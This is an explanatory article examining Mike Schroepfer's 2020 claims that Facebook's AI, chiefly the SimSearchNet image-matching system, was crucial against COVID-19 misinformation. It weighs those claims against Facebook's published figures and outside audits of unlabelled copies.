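# Mike Schroepfer's 2020 claims about AI and COVID-19 misinformation on Facebook

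## What Schroepfer said in 2020, and the circumstances

In the spring of 2020, false claims about COVID-19 spread on Facebook, including a hoax that drinking bleach would cure it. Facebook used software to contain such claims, and on 12 May 2020 its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told reporters that artificial intelligence (AI) was playing "a crucial role" in the effort. He went on to describe a fairly narrow use of AI, a neural network called SimSearchNet that finds altered copies of images fact-checkers have already rated false. Many of the company's usual content reviewers were away from their offices at the time, so his remark also bore on how much of their work AI could take over.

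Schroepfer joined Facebook in 2008 and became chief technology officer in 2013. According to *Facebook chief technology officer Schroepfer to step down* (Wagner, 2021), his most central role was overseeing the AI organisation, which he had helped to build and which develops the tools that find and remove rule-breaking posts. The company calls these "integrity" tools internally. Andrew Bosworth succeeded him on 14 March 2022, according to an appointment letter from Meta (2023), as the company was by then called.

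### The reviewers go home

In 2020 Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers, who decided whether posts broke its rules. Many of them worked for outside contractors. On 16 March the company announced that it would send all its contract reviewers home until further notice. With fewer people available, it said it would "increase our reliance on proactive detection", which is software that looks for violations before any user reports them (Reuters, *Facebook to send content review contract workers home amid virus concerns*, 2020).

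Two days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, explained on a press call why the reviewers could not simply work from home (transcript in Facebook, 2020). He said that people who spend long hours on material such as suicide need mental-health support and enforced breaks, which the offices provided but Facebook could not easily guarantee in the homes of people it did not directly employ. Some of the work also exposed users' private data. The company therefore moved the most sensitive material (suicide and self-injury, child exploitation, and terrorism) to full-time employees. It let some contractors continue working from home on milder tasks. *The coronavirus is forcing tech giants to make a risky bet*, a column from the same month, gives the example of helping to train machine-learning systems.

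Zuckerberg acknowledged that software might not fully fill the gap. For terrorism, where he said the systems already found 98 or 99 percent of what the company took down, he expected Facebook to miss little more than before. In less urgent categories, it might be "a little less effective in the near term". The software could also get worse over time, because it learns from decisions that people have made, and without enough of them, he said, "the training of the AI system degrades". That seems to have happened. In February 2021, Varun Reddy, a Facebook policy manager, acknowledged at a briefing reported by Quartz that the loss of human vetting had changed how effective the AI was over time.

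More automation could also lead platforms to leave more harmful posts up and take more harmless ones down, as WYSU (2020), a public radio station, warned at the end of March. A harmless post that the system wrongly labels or removes is a false positive.

By 12 May, when Facebook (2020) held the press call at which Schroepfer spoke, the shortage had eased but not ended. Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity, said that a majority of reviewers could now work from home, and Zuckerberg added that some had returned to offices voluntarily. But users who tried to report a post saw a notice that Facebook could not look at every report, and Zuckerberg expected "to make more mistakes" until the workforce was back at full strength. So the system Schroepfer described still used human reviewers, though fewer than usual.

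### Reviewers and fact-checkers, removal and labels

Independent fact-checking organisations that work with Facebook, not the reviewers who went home, rated claims about the virus as true or false for the company's labels. A shortage of reviewers therefore did not necessarily mean fewer fact-checks. In May, Zuckerberg said there were more than 60 of these organisations, covering more than 50 languages.

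Facebook handled false posts according to the harm they might do. It removed claims that could put people in imminent physical danger, such as false cures or the claim that the virus was not real, and health authorities advised on which kinds of claim qualified. Other false claims stayed on the site, but when a fact-checker rated one false, Facebook added a warning label and showed it to fewer people.

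Facebook could treat two versions of the same video differently. *Plandemic*, a conspiracy film that went viral in the week before the May call, claimed that wearing a mask could activate a person's own coronavirus and make them ill. Monika Bickert, who was in charge of content policy, said that Facebook was removing the film because of that claim. A New York Times reporter pointed out that people were re-uploading it without the mask passage. Bickert replied that the shortened version was a matter for fact-checkers, and that if they rated it false, Facebook would leave it up but label it and reduce its distribution.

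Facebook had been looking for repeats of debunked material since well before the pandemic. *Seeing the Truth* (2018), an interview on Facebook's own site, describes how a French fact-checker debunked the claim that pricking a stroke victim's finger with a needle could save them. Facebook then used the fact-checker's rating to identify more than 1,400 links that spread the same claim. Pictures are harder to trace because a screenshot or crop of an image looks the same to a person but has different pixels, so a program that compares pixels may treat it as new. In 2020, Schroepfer discussed the problem of such copies, which are called near-duplicates.

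### The press call of 12 May

Schroepfer spoke after Zuckerberg and Rosen on the occasion of Facebook's latest report on how it enforces its rules. He called AI "our best tool for keeping users safe at scale" and said it took a fraction of a second to screen each of the billions of items that people uploaded every day. He then said that one of the company's priorities was to keep harmful misinformation about COVID-19 from spreading on its apps, "an area where AI is playing a crucial role".

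His main example was SimSearchNet. He said warning labels worked, but people were uploading slightly different versions of images to evade the systems. Once a fact-checking partner had marked an image as misinformation, the new network could detect near-perfect matches, including deliberately altered ones. It was checking billions of photos a day. He said this let fact-checkers "focus on new instances of misinformation" instead of variations they had already seen. He also mentioned a separate image-matching system for banned adverts, such as those for face masks, and software that recognises public posts in which people offer or ask for help. Towards the end he said that AI "isn't our only answer" to harmful content.

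A few minutes earlier, Zuckerberg had used "harmful misinformation" to mean the dangerous claims that Facebook removes. Schroepfer used the same phrase when he said where AI was crucial, but the process he described starts with a fact-checker's rating, which normally leads to a label. Read strictly, his evidence concerned misinformation that Facebook labels, and he said nothing specific about how well software was finding the false cures and other claims that Facebook wanted to remove.

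Schroepfer answered no questions on the call. Rosen took the ones about AI, and no reporter asked how many copies SimSearchNet failed to find. Queenie Wong of CNET asked whether reviewers looked for coronavirus misinformation that had gone undetected. Rosen said that the company searched the site using both tools and people, and that in some cases the AI's confidence was too low to remove a post without a human decision. The last questioner asked whether the growing use of AI would mean fewer human moderators in the long run. Rosen replied that people would "remain critical to this work", partly because their decisions supply the data the AI learns from.

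### Quotations from a separate briefing

Several of the remarks that newspapers and websites attributed to Schroepfer that day do not appear in Facebook's transcript and seem to come from a separate briefing. *Facebook makes strides using A.I. to automatically find hate speech* (Kahn, 2020) gives the setting as a call with reporters before the report's release, and these remarks are more technical and more guarded than the prepared ones.

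Engadget's *Facebook deploys AI in its fight against hate speech and misinformation* (2020) quoted Schroepfer on the difficulty of matching images. He said the aim was to treat two pictures as identical when "to a person" they are the same thing. This had to work with "very high accuracy", because Facebook did not want to cover or block a picture that looked very similar but was "qualitatively different". He said the earlier systems had also been accurate, but were "very fragile and brittle" because changing a small number of pixels could defeat them.

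Facebook's technical post of the same day, *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020), illustrates the danger of matching images too loosely. It shows an image with a false banner about the virus, a screenshot of that image, which the system should match, and a nearly identical picture whose banner contains no misinformation. A system that ignores small differences will catch the screenshot, but it may well put a warning on the harmless picture too.

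"Accuracy" here can mean precision, the share of the system's matches that are correct, or recall, the share of all existing copies that the system finds. If a false image exists in 1,000 copies and the software labels 100 posts, 99 of them correctly, its precision is 99 percent but its recall is 9.9 percent, and 901 copies are still circulating without a label.

Schroepfer's insistence on very high accuracy concerned precision, because he wanted to avoid false positives. His complaint about the older systems concerned recall, because they seldom made a wrong match but missed copies of an image that had been altered slightly. SimSearchNet was supposed to find more of the altered copies without mislabelling more innocent pictures. That is a sensible aim, but he gave no figure for precision or recall in the transcript or these press reports.

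"We are not naive," Schroepfer told reporters, as Kahn reported. He said AI was "not the solution to every single problem" and that humans would stay involved for the foreseeable future. He wanted people to make the final decisions, "especially when the situation is nuanced", and to have "power tools" for doing so. If a human reviewer decided that a whole class of images was misinformation, he wanted Facebook to be able to apply that decision to similar content on Facebook and Instagram without anyone having to search for it. (For COVID-19 labels, the decision would have come from a fact-checker; accounts of the briefing tend to blur the two jobs.) Under this arrangement, a person judges the original image, but the software decides whether a later upload is the same image for most copies.

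Schroepfer's most important concession appeared in MIT Technology Review, where he said that building a classifier that understands content it has never seen before "takes time and a lot of data". A classifier is a model that learns from many labelled examples to sort new material into categories, such as hate speech and everything else. Unlike SimSearchNet, it does not need a stored original to compare a post with. A working classifier for COVID-19 misinformation would recognise a false claim on its first appearance, before any fact-checker had reviewed it.

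In the spring of 2020, Facebook had little time and little training data. The disease was new and the rumours about it changed from week to week, so examples of one month's hoaxes were of limited use against the next month's. Facebook also had fewer human decisions to train on after its reviewers went home. By Schroepfer's own account, the technology it could deploy quickly worked only on claims that fact-checkers had already reviewed. A false claim could circulate freely until then, and better matching could shorten that delay only indirectly, by leaving fact-checkers more time.

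### Later in 2020

Schroepfer explained the same limit more fully in a long Q&A that the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published that summer. He said that training a model on examples labelled by people was "amazingly effective", but that it could go no faster than people could assemble the examples. When the subject matter shifts quickly, engineers must gather new examples and "retrain the whole thing". He had hopes for self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on raw text by predicting missing words, but the uses he described were in language understanding and hate speech, not in telling true medical claims from false ones.

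He also said that a user might post something not yet known to be misinformation, and that when a fact-check comes in the next day, Facebook scans again and may find the post. The system can therefore check old posts as well as new ones, but it doesn't help people who saw the post on the first day.

Schroepfer said people often imagine that the end state will be a fully automated system, but added, "I don't see that world coming anytime soon." Zuckerberg had sounded more optimistic two years earlier, when he told Congress that in the long term AI tools would be "the scalable way to identify and root out most of this harmful content" (quoted in Fortune, 2021). The two views are compatible, since Zuckerberg was talking about the long term and Schroepfer about the next few years, but Schroepfer's was the one that applied during the pandemic.

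Asked in the interview whether it was true that Facebook employed 35,000 moderators, Schroepfer said yes, but that number needs correcting. According to the magazine's introduction, 15,000 of these people were content reviewers and the other 20,000 worked on safety and security.

He returned to the subject on a press call on 19 November, when Facebook published its third-quarter figures. "We can amplify the work of human reviewers," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook says upgraded AI models spot nearly 95% of hate speech* (2020), and people could then spend their time on "the harder, more nuanced and subtle things". His post that day, *Where AI fits in the battle against hate speech* (Schroepfer, 2020), called for a combination of human expertise and technology. The day before, more than 200 moderators had sent Facebook a letter demanding safer working conditions, because the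 company had called many of them back to offices. The Verge Today (2020) quoted moderators' complaint that the "AI wasn't up to the job". Rosen answered on the call that Facebook could not send its most graphic material to people at home.

In November Schroepfer also gave his clearest COVID-19 example, which Kahn (2020) reported in *Facebook's A.I. is getting better at finding malicious content*. Facebook had taken down posts falsely claiming that surgical masks contained known carcinogens, after fact-checkers had reviewed them. An AI system then automatically blocked a later post that used slightly different wording and a similar but not identical picture of a mask. This goes further than what he had described in May. SimSearchNet looked for the same picture with small alterations, whereas here both the words and the picture had changed, and Facebook blocked the post instead of labelling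 it. A system that looks for resemblances as well as copies can catch more, but the distinction he had drawn in May between the same thing and something merely similar then matters more. The later post was still a variation on a claim that people had already examined.

*Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020), another Facebook post from 19 November, describes a more modest use of AI on claims that no one had yet checked. The software picks out new posts that may contain false claims and sends them to fact-checkers, who decide whether the claims are false.

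### What he claimed and what he did not

Schroepfer said that once people had judged an image false, software could find near-identical versions of it among billions of photos a day, so fact-checkers didn't have to judge the same picture again. By November he had extended the claim to posts that resembled a known hoax without copying it. His statement that matching had to be very accurate described a requirement, not the system's measured accuracy.

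Schroepfer did not claim that AI could judge whether a new statement about the virus was true, and he came close to saying that it could not yet do so in his remark about time and data. He also did not say that software had replaced the absent reviewers, or that it caught all the copies or any particular share of them. The tool was "crucial" to the labelling because Facebook could not have labelled images on that scale by hand, but it could still have missed most of the copies in circulation.

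## Facebook's own account of the system and its figures

Facebook published more about how SimSearchNet works than about its performance. The company's technical post of 12 May outlines the process. Its researchers filled in much of the missing detail over the next two years in papers on the general problem of finding copied images.

### How the matching works

After a fact-checker rates an image false, a neural network turns the image into a short list of numbers, called a descriptor, which Facebook stores in a database of debunked images. When someone uploads a picture, the network computes its descriptor, and a search program looks for the nearest ones in the database. The smaller the distance between two descriptors, the more alike the pictures should be. If the distance is below a set threshold, the system treats the upload as a copy and adds the warning label.

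*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes the system Facebook was running a year after Schroepfer's claims. It computed several descriptors for each image, some with conventional software and some with neural networks, and compared new uploads with a database of hundreds of millions of images. To find copies posted before an image was rated, a platform may have to search hundreds of billions or trillions of descriptors.

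A much simpler method is to check whether two files contain exactly the same bits. This takes little computation and almost never produces a false match, but it can't match a screenshot to the original image, because the phone redraws the picture at a different size and may include buttons and comments around it.

A neural network can learn to ignore such changes. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) explain how they trained SSCD, a later Facebook model that gives each image a descriptor made of 512 numbers. They took unlabelled pictures and made two altered versions of each, for example by cropping it, blurring it or pasting text or emoji over it. The network then learned to give versions of the same picture similar descriptors and to keep those of different pictures far apart.

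But a network that has learned to ignore added text will also ignore text that changes an image's meaning. If someone writes "this is wrong" across a false poster, the poster becomes a correction. Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies if they come from the same source picture. The corrected poster counts as a copy by that definition, but it would be a mistake to put a warning label on it. They acknowledge that SSCD is "not precise when matching images composed entirely of text", which would include a screenshot of a written post. It also has trouble with images that share a layout, as many memes do. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset cleaned with SSCD, shows examples of such false matches.

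Schroepfer raised the same problem in November 2020. According to Engadget's *Facebook hopes its new AI moderation tools can further counter hate speech*, he said that Facebook set "very, very, very high thresholds" for matching altered copies because a single added "not" or "no" could reverse a post's meaning. (He meant that the system had to be very confident of a match, so the permitted distance between descriptors was small.)

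### What a strict threshold costs

A hypothetical example shows why Facebook had to be so strict. Suppose people upload a billion images a day, and a million of them are copies of debunked images. With a loose threshold, the system finds 90 percent of the copies and wrongly matches one in every 10,000 other images. With a strict threshold, it finds only half the copies but wrongly matches one in every million other images.

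| Hypothetical results for one day | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Copies labelled | 900,000 | 500,000 |
| Copies missed | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Other images wrongly labelled | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |

With an error rate of one in 10,000, the loose threshold produces about three million wrong labels a month. The strict threshold prevents nearly all of them but leaves five times as many copies without a label. The share of labels that are wrong also depends on how common the copies are. If there were only 100,000 copies a day, the loose threshold would still produce about 100,000 wrong labels a day, and more than half of all its labels would be wrong.

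Douze and colleagues make a similar calculation from a test with a million reference images. At one threshold, a system finds 6,000 of 10,000 copies and makes 1,500 false matches, for a precision of 80 percent. If the reference collection grows to ten million images and the number of true copies stays the same, the false matches rise to 15,000 and precision falls to about 29 percent. They write that copy detection at large scale therefore "typically operates in the high precision (and low recall) regime".

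That remark is about the whole field and gives no figure for "low". But it comes from researchers who knew Facebook's production system, and their paper lists matching fact-checked misinformation among its uses. The remark suggests that a system as accurate as Schroepfer wanted would probably miss a substantial share of altered copies.

The paper introduced a public contest, the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, which drew about 200 participants. Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022) report in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* that the hardest copies to find were severe crops and images hidden inside unrelated ones, when the pixels had also been altered. The organisers deliberately made the alterations harder than those Facebook usually sees, so the contest scores can't be used to estimate how many copies SimSearchNet missed. However, Douze and colleagues point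 out that a user whose picture is blocked by a real platform finds out at once, and can change it slightly and try again.

### Masks in adverts and on Marketplace

Facebook used different software to enforce its temporary ban on selling face masks, hand sanitiser, disinfecting wipes and COVID-19 test kits. This software looked for objects in adverts, whereas SimSearchNet compares whole pictures. According to Facebook's May post, engineers extracted objects such as masks from banned adverts and stored them in a database. The system then compared small details of each new advert with the stored objects, so it could recognise a mask that an advertiser had cropped, rotated or pasted onto a new background. It rejected matching adverts automatically.

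The company also used the matches to find more pictures of masks and to retrain a classifier. With the classifier, it stopped more than ten times as many mask adverts as with matching alone. For Marketplace, where people photograph their own goods in all kinds of settings, engineers trained classifiers on public photos of the banned products. To reduce false positives, they added thousands of pictures of things a model might mistake for a mask. They ran the finished models on old listings as well as new ones.

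Facebook could quickly build a classifier for mask adverts because masks look much the same from week to week and the ban covered all such adverts, whether or not their claims were true. Schroepfer said the company lacked this kind of classifier for new false claims.

Facebook tolerated more mistakes with adverts than with hate speech. Engadget reported that the company required high confidence before acting on a post as hate speech, because it did not want to take down harmless posts, but that its threshold for spammy adverts was "quite low". A low threshold catches more banned adverts but also produces more false positives. These can do harm, because some of the adverts removed may be honest attempts to get masks to people who need them. Zuckerberg said on the May press call that it was sometimes hard to tell such attempts from exploitative sales.

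Facebook said it had removed more than 2.5 million pieces of content selling these products since 1 March. It did not say how many of them were honest offers, how many banned sales it had missed, or how much the image systems had contributed to the removals. The figure is also a poor measure of misinformation, because an advert can break the ban without making a false claim about the virus.

### The changes of November 2020

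On 19 November Facebook announced SimSearchNet++, an improved version of its matching system. It was better at matching images that had been cropped, blurred, screenshotted or combined into collages. For images containing text, it also used optical character recognition to check the words. This partly addresses the problem of the added "not", since the check can help distinguish posters that look the same but have different words.

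Facebook said the new version had "improved recall" and kept "extremely high precision", but it gave no numbers for either version. If recall improved, the system announced in May had been missing copies that the new one could find.

The same post described software for recognizing claims that people had reworded or illustrated differently. One part, ObjectDNA, analyzes the main objects in a picture and ignores the background. Another, LASER, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings are close together, even in different languages. Facebook gave the example of two captions, "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe", which make the same claim in almost entirely different words.

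Similar meaning is a less reliable basis for a label than a shared source picture, because two posts about the same subject can make opposite claims. Facebook wrote that it would flag the new variations to fact-checkers for review. But in Schroepfer's example of the mask-carcinogen hoax from the same week, an AI system had blocked the reworded post automatically. Facebook did not explain when it would leave the decision to a person.

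### Counting labels

Facebook's main evidence that the labelling worked was the number of labels. In April 2020 it labelled about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content, based on about 7,500 articles by fact-checkers, or roughly 6,700 pieces per article. Fact-checking organisations could not have found all those posts by hand, so the count supports Schroepfer's claim that software greatly extended their work.

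Facebook never divided its totals by type of content or by method, so they don't show how much of this labelling SimSearchNet did. KTVU's *Facebook to warn users who viewed coronavirus hoaxes*, published in April, reports that the March labels covered videos, posts and articles. A program may need only to compare web addresses to label every post that links to one debunked article. Facebook had also labelled some 40 million posts in March, two months before it announced SimSearchNet.

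Facebook's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020) gives the March figure and the number of articles behind it, about 4,000, which works out to about 10,000 posts per article. From March to April, the number of articles nearly doubled, while the number of labels rose by only a quarter. The totals don't show why. Later hoaxes may have spread less widely, fact-checkers may have written more often about claims they had already covered, or the software may have found a smaller share of the copies.

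Facebook later gave a total of about 98 million labels for the second quarter. If that is a simple sum of the monthly counts, May and June together had slightly fewer than April alone. By October the total since March had reached about 167 million, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Used AI To Identify 95% Of The Hate Speech It Removed*. Labeling therefore seems to have slowed considerably over the summer, although a post labeled in two different months may have counted in both monthly figures but only once in the longer total. A drop in labels could mean that fewer people were posting the hoaxes, or that Facebook was missing more of the copies.

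(The 180 million warnings in Facebook's November post are a separate count. They covered debunked content on any subject, including the election, that people in the United States viewed between 1 March and Election Day.)

Interpreting these totals requires knowing how many labels were correct and how many copies went unlabelled. Facebook published neither figure in its May and November posts. It could have estimated the first by checking a random sample of labelled posts. Meta now does this for content it removes, as *Precision* explains, and published its first worldwide result in December 2025. About one in ten removals was a mistake, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). That figure covers removals under the company's own rules five years later, so it does not show how accurate the 2020 labels were.

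### The 95 percent

Zuckerberg said on the May call that Facebook had "a good sense" that the labels worked, because 95 percent of the time people who saw one did not click through to the content. The company had given the same percentage for March.

Facebook did not say how often people open similar posts that have no label. Most people scroll past most links, so if 93 percent would have ignored a certain article anyway, a rate of 95 percent means the label made little difference. A fair test would show the same post to similar people with and without the label and compare how many opened it. Facebook published no such comparison with the figure.

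The 95 percent figure may be more impressive for pictures than this suggests. Facebook told the UK Parliament that it covered false posts with the label, so a user had to click to see what was underneath. Without the cover, anyone scrolling past would have seen the picture. But Facebook gave a single percentage for all kinds of content, so readers cannot tell how much of it reflects hidden pictures and how much reflects links that few people would have opened anyway. The figure also does not measure whether people believed the claim, and it leaves out everyone who saw a copy the system missed.

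### The 88.8 percent

Another figure from 12 May, 88.8 percent, is a proactive rate for hate speech, not COVID-19 misinformation. It comes from Facebook's *AI advances to better detect hate speech* (2020). Meta's *Proactive rate* defines this rate as the amount of content the company found and acted on before any user reported it, divided by all the content it acted on.

The proactive rate leaves out the posts Facebook missed. If Facebook removes 100 hateful posts and its software found 89 of them before anyone complained, the rate is 89 percent whether ten more such posts remain on the site or ten thousand. Guy Rosen acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

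Journalists nevertheless gave the figure a wider meaning. Axios' *Coronavirus puts new stresses on Facebook's content review systems* reported that AI "now accounts for nearly 89% of Facebook's content removal". Facebook's own wording may have encouraged the mistake. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition*, Rosen wrote that the company could detect "almost 90% of the content we remove" before anyone reported it, and only the surrounding sentences show that he meant hate speech. When the hate speech rate rose to about 95 percent in the autumn, Kahn, who had described it correctly in May, wrote in Fortune that Facebook could automatically flag more than 94 percent of the hate speech on its sites. That would be its recall, the share of all hate speech that it detects, but the rate covered only the hate speech that Facebook removed.

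Axios's figure of 89 percent is too low for removals as a whole. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives separate rates for 12 policy areas, from about 16 percent for bullying to 99.9 percent for spam in the first quarter. Facebook removed more than a billion pieces of spam a quarter and fewer than ten million pieces of hate speech, so the overall rate must have been well above 89 percent. Misinformation was not one of the 12 areas, but a reader of Axios could easily have concluded that AI was catching 89 percent of that too.

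### Posts and views

Facebook's executives said the most important measure was prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. The company estimates it by having reviewers judge a sample of what people have viewed. Prevalence therefore includes material that the software missed, and it gives more weight to posts that more people saw.

Schroepfer argued for this measure in November, according to Engadget, saying that taking down a thousand posts "that no one was going to see anyway" didn't really matter, but catching one post just before it went viral could have "a massive, massive impact". By that standard, 50 million labels could represent a great deal of protection or very little, because the total counts a copy with three viewers the same as one with three million. Facebook did not report how many people had seen each post before its label appeared.

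In the spring of 2020 Facebook stopped collecting some of the data it needed to measure prevalence, or how often people saw a given kind of content. Zuckerberg said on the May call that the company had "stopped sampling and labeling content for measurement" so that it could concentrate on removing harmful content. In August, Rosen wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook still had no second-quarter prevalence figures for nudity or for violent and graphic content. In November the company published its first prevalence figure for hate speech, 10 or 11 views in every 10,000. The reports had no category for misinformation, so even after sampling resumed they gave no estimate of how often people saw false claims about the virus.

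## Outside tests of what the system missed

The evidence about copies that SimSearchNet missed comes from outsiders who took claims that fact-checkers had rated false, searched Facebook for posts repeating those claims, and counted how many had a warning label. Most used CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned search tool that covered pages and public groups but not private groups. Nobody outside the company could list every copy of an image, so these counts give only a rough idea of the share of copies the system caught.

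Two of the counts predate the announcement of SimSearchNet. The Reuters Institute's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* examined 225 pieces of misinformation that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading by the end of March 2020. Of those on Facebook, 24 percent were still up without a label. The researchers looked only at the first or main post that the fact-checkers had identified, so Facebook did not have to match anything to find it. (Some of the fact-checkers may not have been Facebook's partners, in which case the company may not have had their ratings.)

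The campaign group Avaaz (2020) published a similar study on 15 April. According to The Markup's *Want to find a misinformed public?* (2020), 41 percent of the false content Avaaz had collected was still active on the site, and Facebook's partners had debunked nearly two-thirds of that. So a false rating did not always lead to a label, even when nobody had altered the post.

### The Tow Center's search

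The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran the most detailed test, reported in CJR's *Five Days of Facebook Fact-Checking* (2020). It covers 1 to 5 October 2020, from President Trump's COVID-19 diagnosis to his release from hospital. In those days Facebook's ten US fact-checking partners debunked more than 70 claims about Trump's illness, the pandemic, the election and other topics.

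For each claim, the researchers searched for key phrases from the original post. CrowdTangle could also search the words inside pictures, so they could find memes and screenshots. They tried to collect at least 20 posts per claim and opened each one to see whether it had a label. They did this from 6 to 14 October, and on 16 October they ran an automated check for labels added late.

They found more than 1,100 posts on Facebook and Instagram that repeated the debunked claims. Fewer than half had a label.

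Fifteen of the claims, with 275 posts, were about COVID-19 or vaccines. Facebook labeled the highest shares of posts for two of these claims. By 6 October it had labeled 29 of 44 posts (66 percent) sharing a picture of bacteria that had supposedly grown from a face mask. By 10 October it had labeled 26 of 37 posts (70 percent) sharing a story about plans for forced vaccination. Even for these claims, it had missed about a third of the posts the researchers found. The first count came within days of the fact-check, so Facebook may have labeled more of those posts later.

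Posts did not always get labels with time, though. On 4 October, fact-checkers first debunked a claim that Trump had boarded his helicopter with a portable oxygen device. Six days later, 65 percent of the 41 posts repeating it had no label, and a week after that 27 posts were still up without one. Three of those had lost their Facebook labels after a Twitter user deleted the tweet they linked to, although they still displayed the tweet's text from a stored copy. In another case, a user shared the same post on Facebook and Instagram, and only the Facebook version had a label.

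The sample is an imperfect measure of SimSearchNet because it mixes pictures with links, videos and written posts, which other software handled. It also leaves out most of what people saw. A link to the forced-vaccination story had more than 700,000 interactions (likes, comments and shares) across Facebook, but only 42,000 of them were on public posts. The researchers could not check whether labelling in private groups was better or worse.

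Schroepfer said that matching let fact-checkers concentrate on new misinformation, but some of the fact-checkers the researchers also interviewed were still dealing with repeated claims by hand. One partner organisation had an employee whose job was to attach existing fact-checks to new posts making the same claim. Another often spent a day at the end of the week searching by keyword for repeats that Facebook had missed. The software may well have spared them far more of this work than it left.

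Facebook told CJR that it used technology "to identify near-identical versions across Facebook and Instagram". It did not explain the inconsistencies the researchers had sent it.

### Avaaz and the 738 posts

Avaaz's *How Facebook's AI is failing American voters ahead of Election Day*, published on 9 October 2020, quotes the statement in Facebook's May announcement that its AI could recognise near-duplicates and apply labels to them, then reports how often labels were missing.

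Avaaz searched CrowdTangle for posts making claims that Facebook's US partners had debunked. It found 1,776 posts from October 2019 to early August 2020, mainly memes, photos and status updates, according to MPR News' *Tiny changes let false claims about COVID-19, voting evade Facebook fact checks*. Of these, 738, or 42 percent, had no label. The unlabeled posts had received 5.6 million interactions, and Avaaz estimated from CrowdTangle data that people had viewed them 142 million times, or about 25 times per interaction.

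The sample was largely about the US election, with many posts about Joe Biden, Trump and postal voting, so the 42 percent is not a rate for COVID-19 misinformation. Avaaz was also campaigning for Facebook to label more and to notify everyone who had seen a false post, which gave it a reason to look for failures. However, CNN's *Facebook can't catch misinformation it's already identified as false, activist group says* reports that the network's journalists checked and confirmed several of the examples.

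Avaaz gave Facebook its evidence on 1 October. About six days later, Facebook had labelled 4 percent of the 738 posts and another 3 percent had disappeared, leaving 93 percent up without a label. This result doesn't measure how well the software matched posts, because Avaaz had already told Facebook where they were. Facebook may have been slow, or it may have decided that many of the posts differed too much from the ones its fact-checkers had rated. In the second case, the 42 percent figure overstates what the software missed.

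Facebook's public replies don't make clear which it was. It told NPR, whose report MPR News carried, that the findings "don't accurately reflect the actions we've taken", and said it had penalised most of the pages and groups Avaaz had identified, for example by showing their posts to fewer people. Such a penalty would limit the reach of an unlabelled post, but people who still saw the post wouldn't learn from the penalty that it was false. Facebook also said it was "working to improve our ability to action on similar posts". Six weeks later it announced the improved version of SimSearchNet.

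Facebook also penalised pages that repeatedly shared false posts, but a copy that the system missed and left unlabelled might not count against the page. Avaaz found 119 pages that had shared misinformation at least three times in a year, and 46 of them had shared unlabelled versions of debunked posts.

### The European follow-up

Avaaz's *Left Behind* (2021) repeats the group's April 2020 study a year later, after the November upgrade. It follows 135 false or misleading posts about the coronavirus, in English, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, which appeared between 7 December 2020 and 7 February 2021. Facebook had labelled or removed 55 percent of them, compared with 56 percent the year before. (Avaaz could not tell whether Facebook or the user had removed a post.)

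The results varied by language. Facebook had taken no action on 26 percent of the English posts that US fact-checkers had debunked, compared with 56 percent of posts in the other four languages. In Italian, it had not acted on 20 of the 29 posts. Some of these groups are very small, and the Portuguese group had only ten posts.

About a third of the posts Facebook took no action on had been fact-checked only by organisations outside its programme, so the software had no partner's rating to work from. Facebook failed to act on roughly 30 percent of the whole sample despite having a rating. That figure is the fairer one for judging the system, though it includes slow or missing labels on original posts as well as missed copies.

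Avaaz separately searched for exact copies ("clones") and slightly changed versions ("variants") of seven of the false stories. It found 51 posts, of which 63 percent had no label. In one case, 11 of 12 Spanish-language posts claiming that masks cause cancer were unlabelled. But Avaaz included a post only if it could find at least one labelled and one unlabelled version of the same item, which excluded items on which Facebook had labelled all of the copies or none of them. The 63 percent is therefore evidence that Facebook labelled these stories inconsistently, but it can't be used to estimate how often Facebook missed copies in general.

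The study also tried to measure how long posts stayed up without a label. On average, 28 days passed between a post's publication and the day Facebook labelled it or it disappeared. The average was 24 days for English posts and 30 for the others. These figures come from 26 posts, which Avaaz checked daily until something changed. The sample excluded posts that already had a label when the team found them, so it probably favoured slow cases. In the larger sample, fact-checkers published their verdicts an average of nine days after a post appeared. Avaaz warns that the 28-day and nine-day averages come from different samples and cannot be directly compared, though it thinks they suggest that labelling took much longer than checking.

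Facebook responded that the report was "based on a small sample of data" and pointed to its 167 million labels, according to Stickings in *Facebook 'fails to clamp down on Covid-19 misinformation in Europe'*. The objection is fair, especially for the delays, but only Facebook had the data for a larger study.

### False adverts as a test

In April 2020, a reporter at Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, wrote seven false adverts and submitted them to Facebook, rather than searching for existing posts. Consumer Reports' *Facebook Approved Ads with Coronavirus Misinformation* explains that Facebook screens adverts before they run, mainly with automated software. Human moderators review some adverts but mostly tag content to train the software.

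The reporter created a fake organisation with a new account and an empty page. According to UCLA, the adverts claimed, among other things, that the virus was a hoax, that social distancing made no difference and that people should drink small doses of bleach. Facebook approved all seven. The reporter scheduled them for a later date and never let them run.

Facebook had recently banned mask sales, and it at first rejected one of the adverts, apparently because the photo showed a respirator-style mask. It accepted the advert when the reporter swapped the photo for a very similar one. A single picture is little evidence of how reliable the mask detector was, and Facebook did not describe its improved systems for mask adverts until the following month.

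After Consumer Reports contacted it, Facebook disabled the account and confirmed that all seven adverts broke its rules. A spokesperson said the company had removed millions of adverts and listings and was "always working to improve our enforcement systems". The reporter called the evidence anecdotal and thought Facebook would probably have caught the adverts eventually if they had run.

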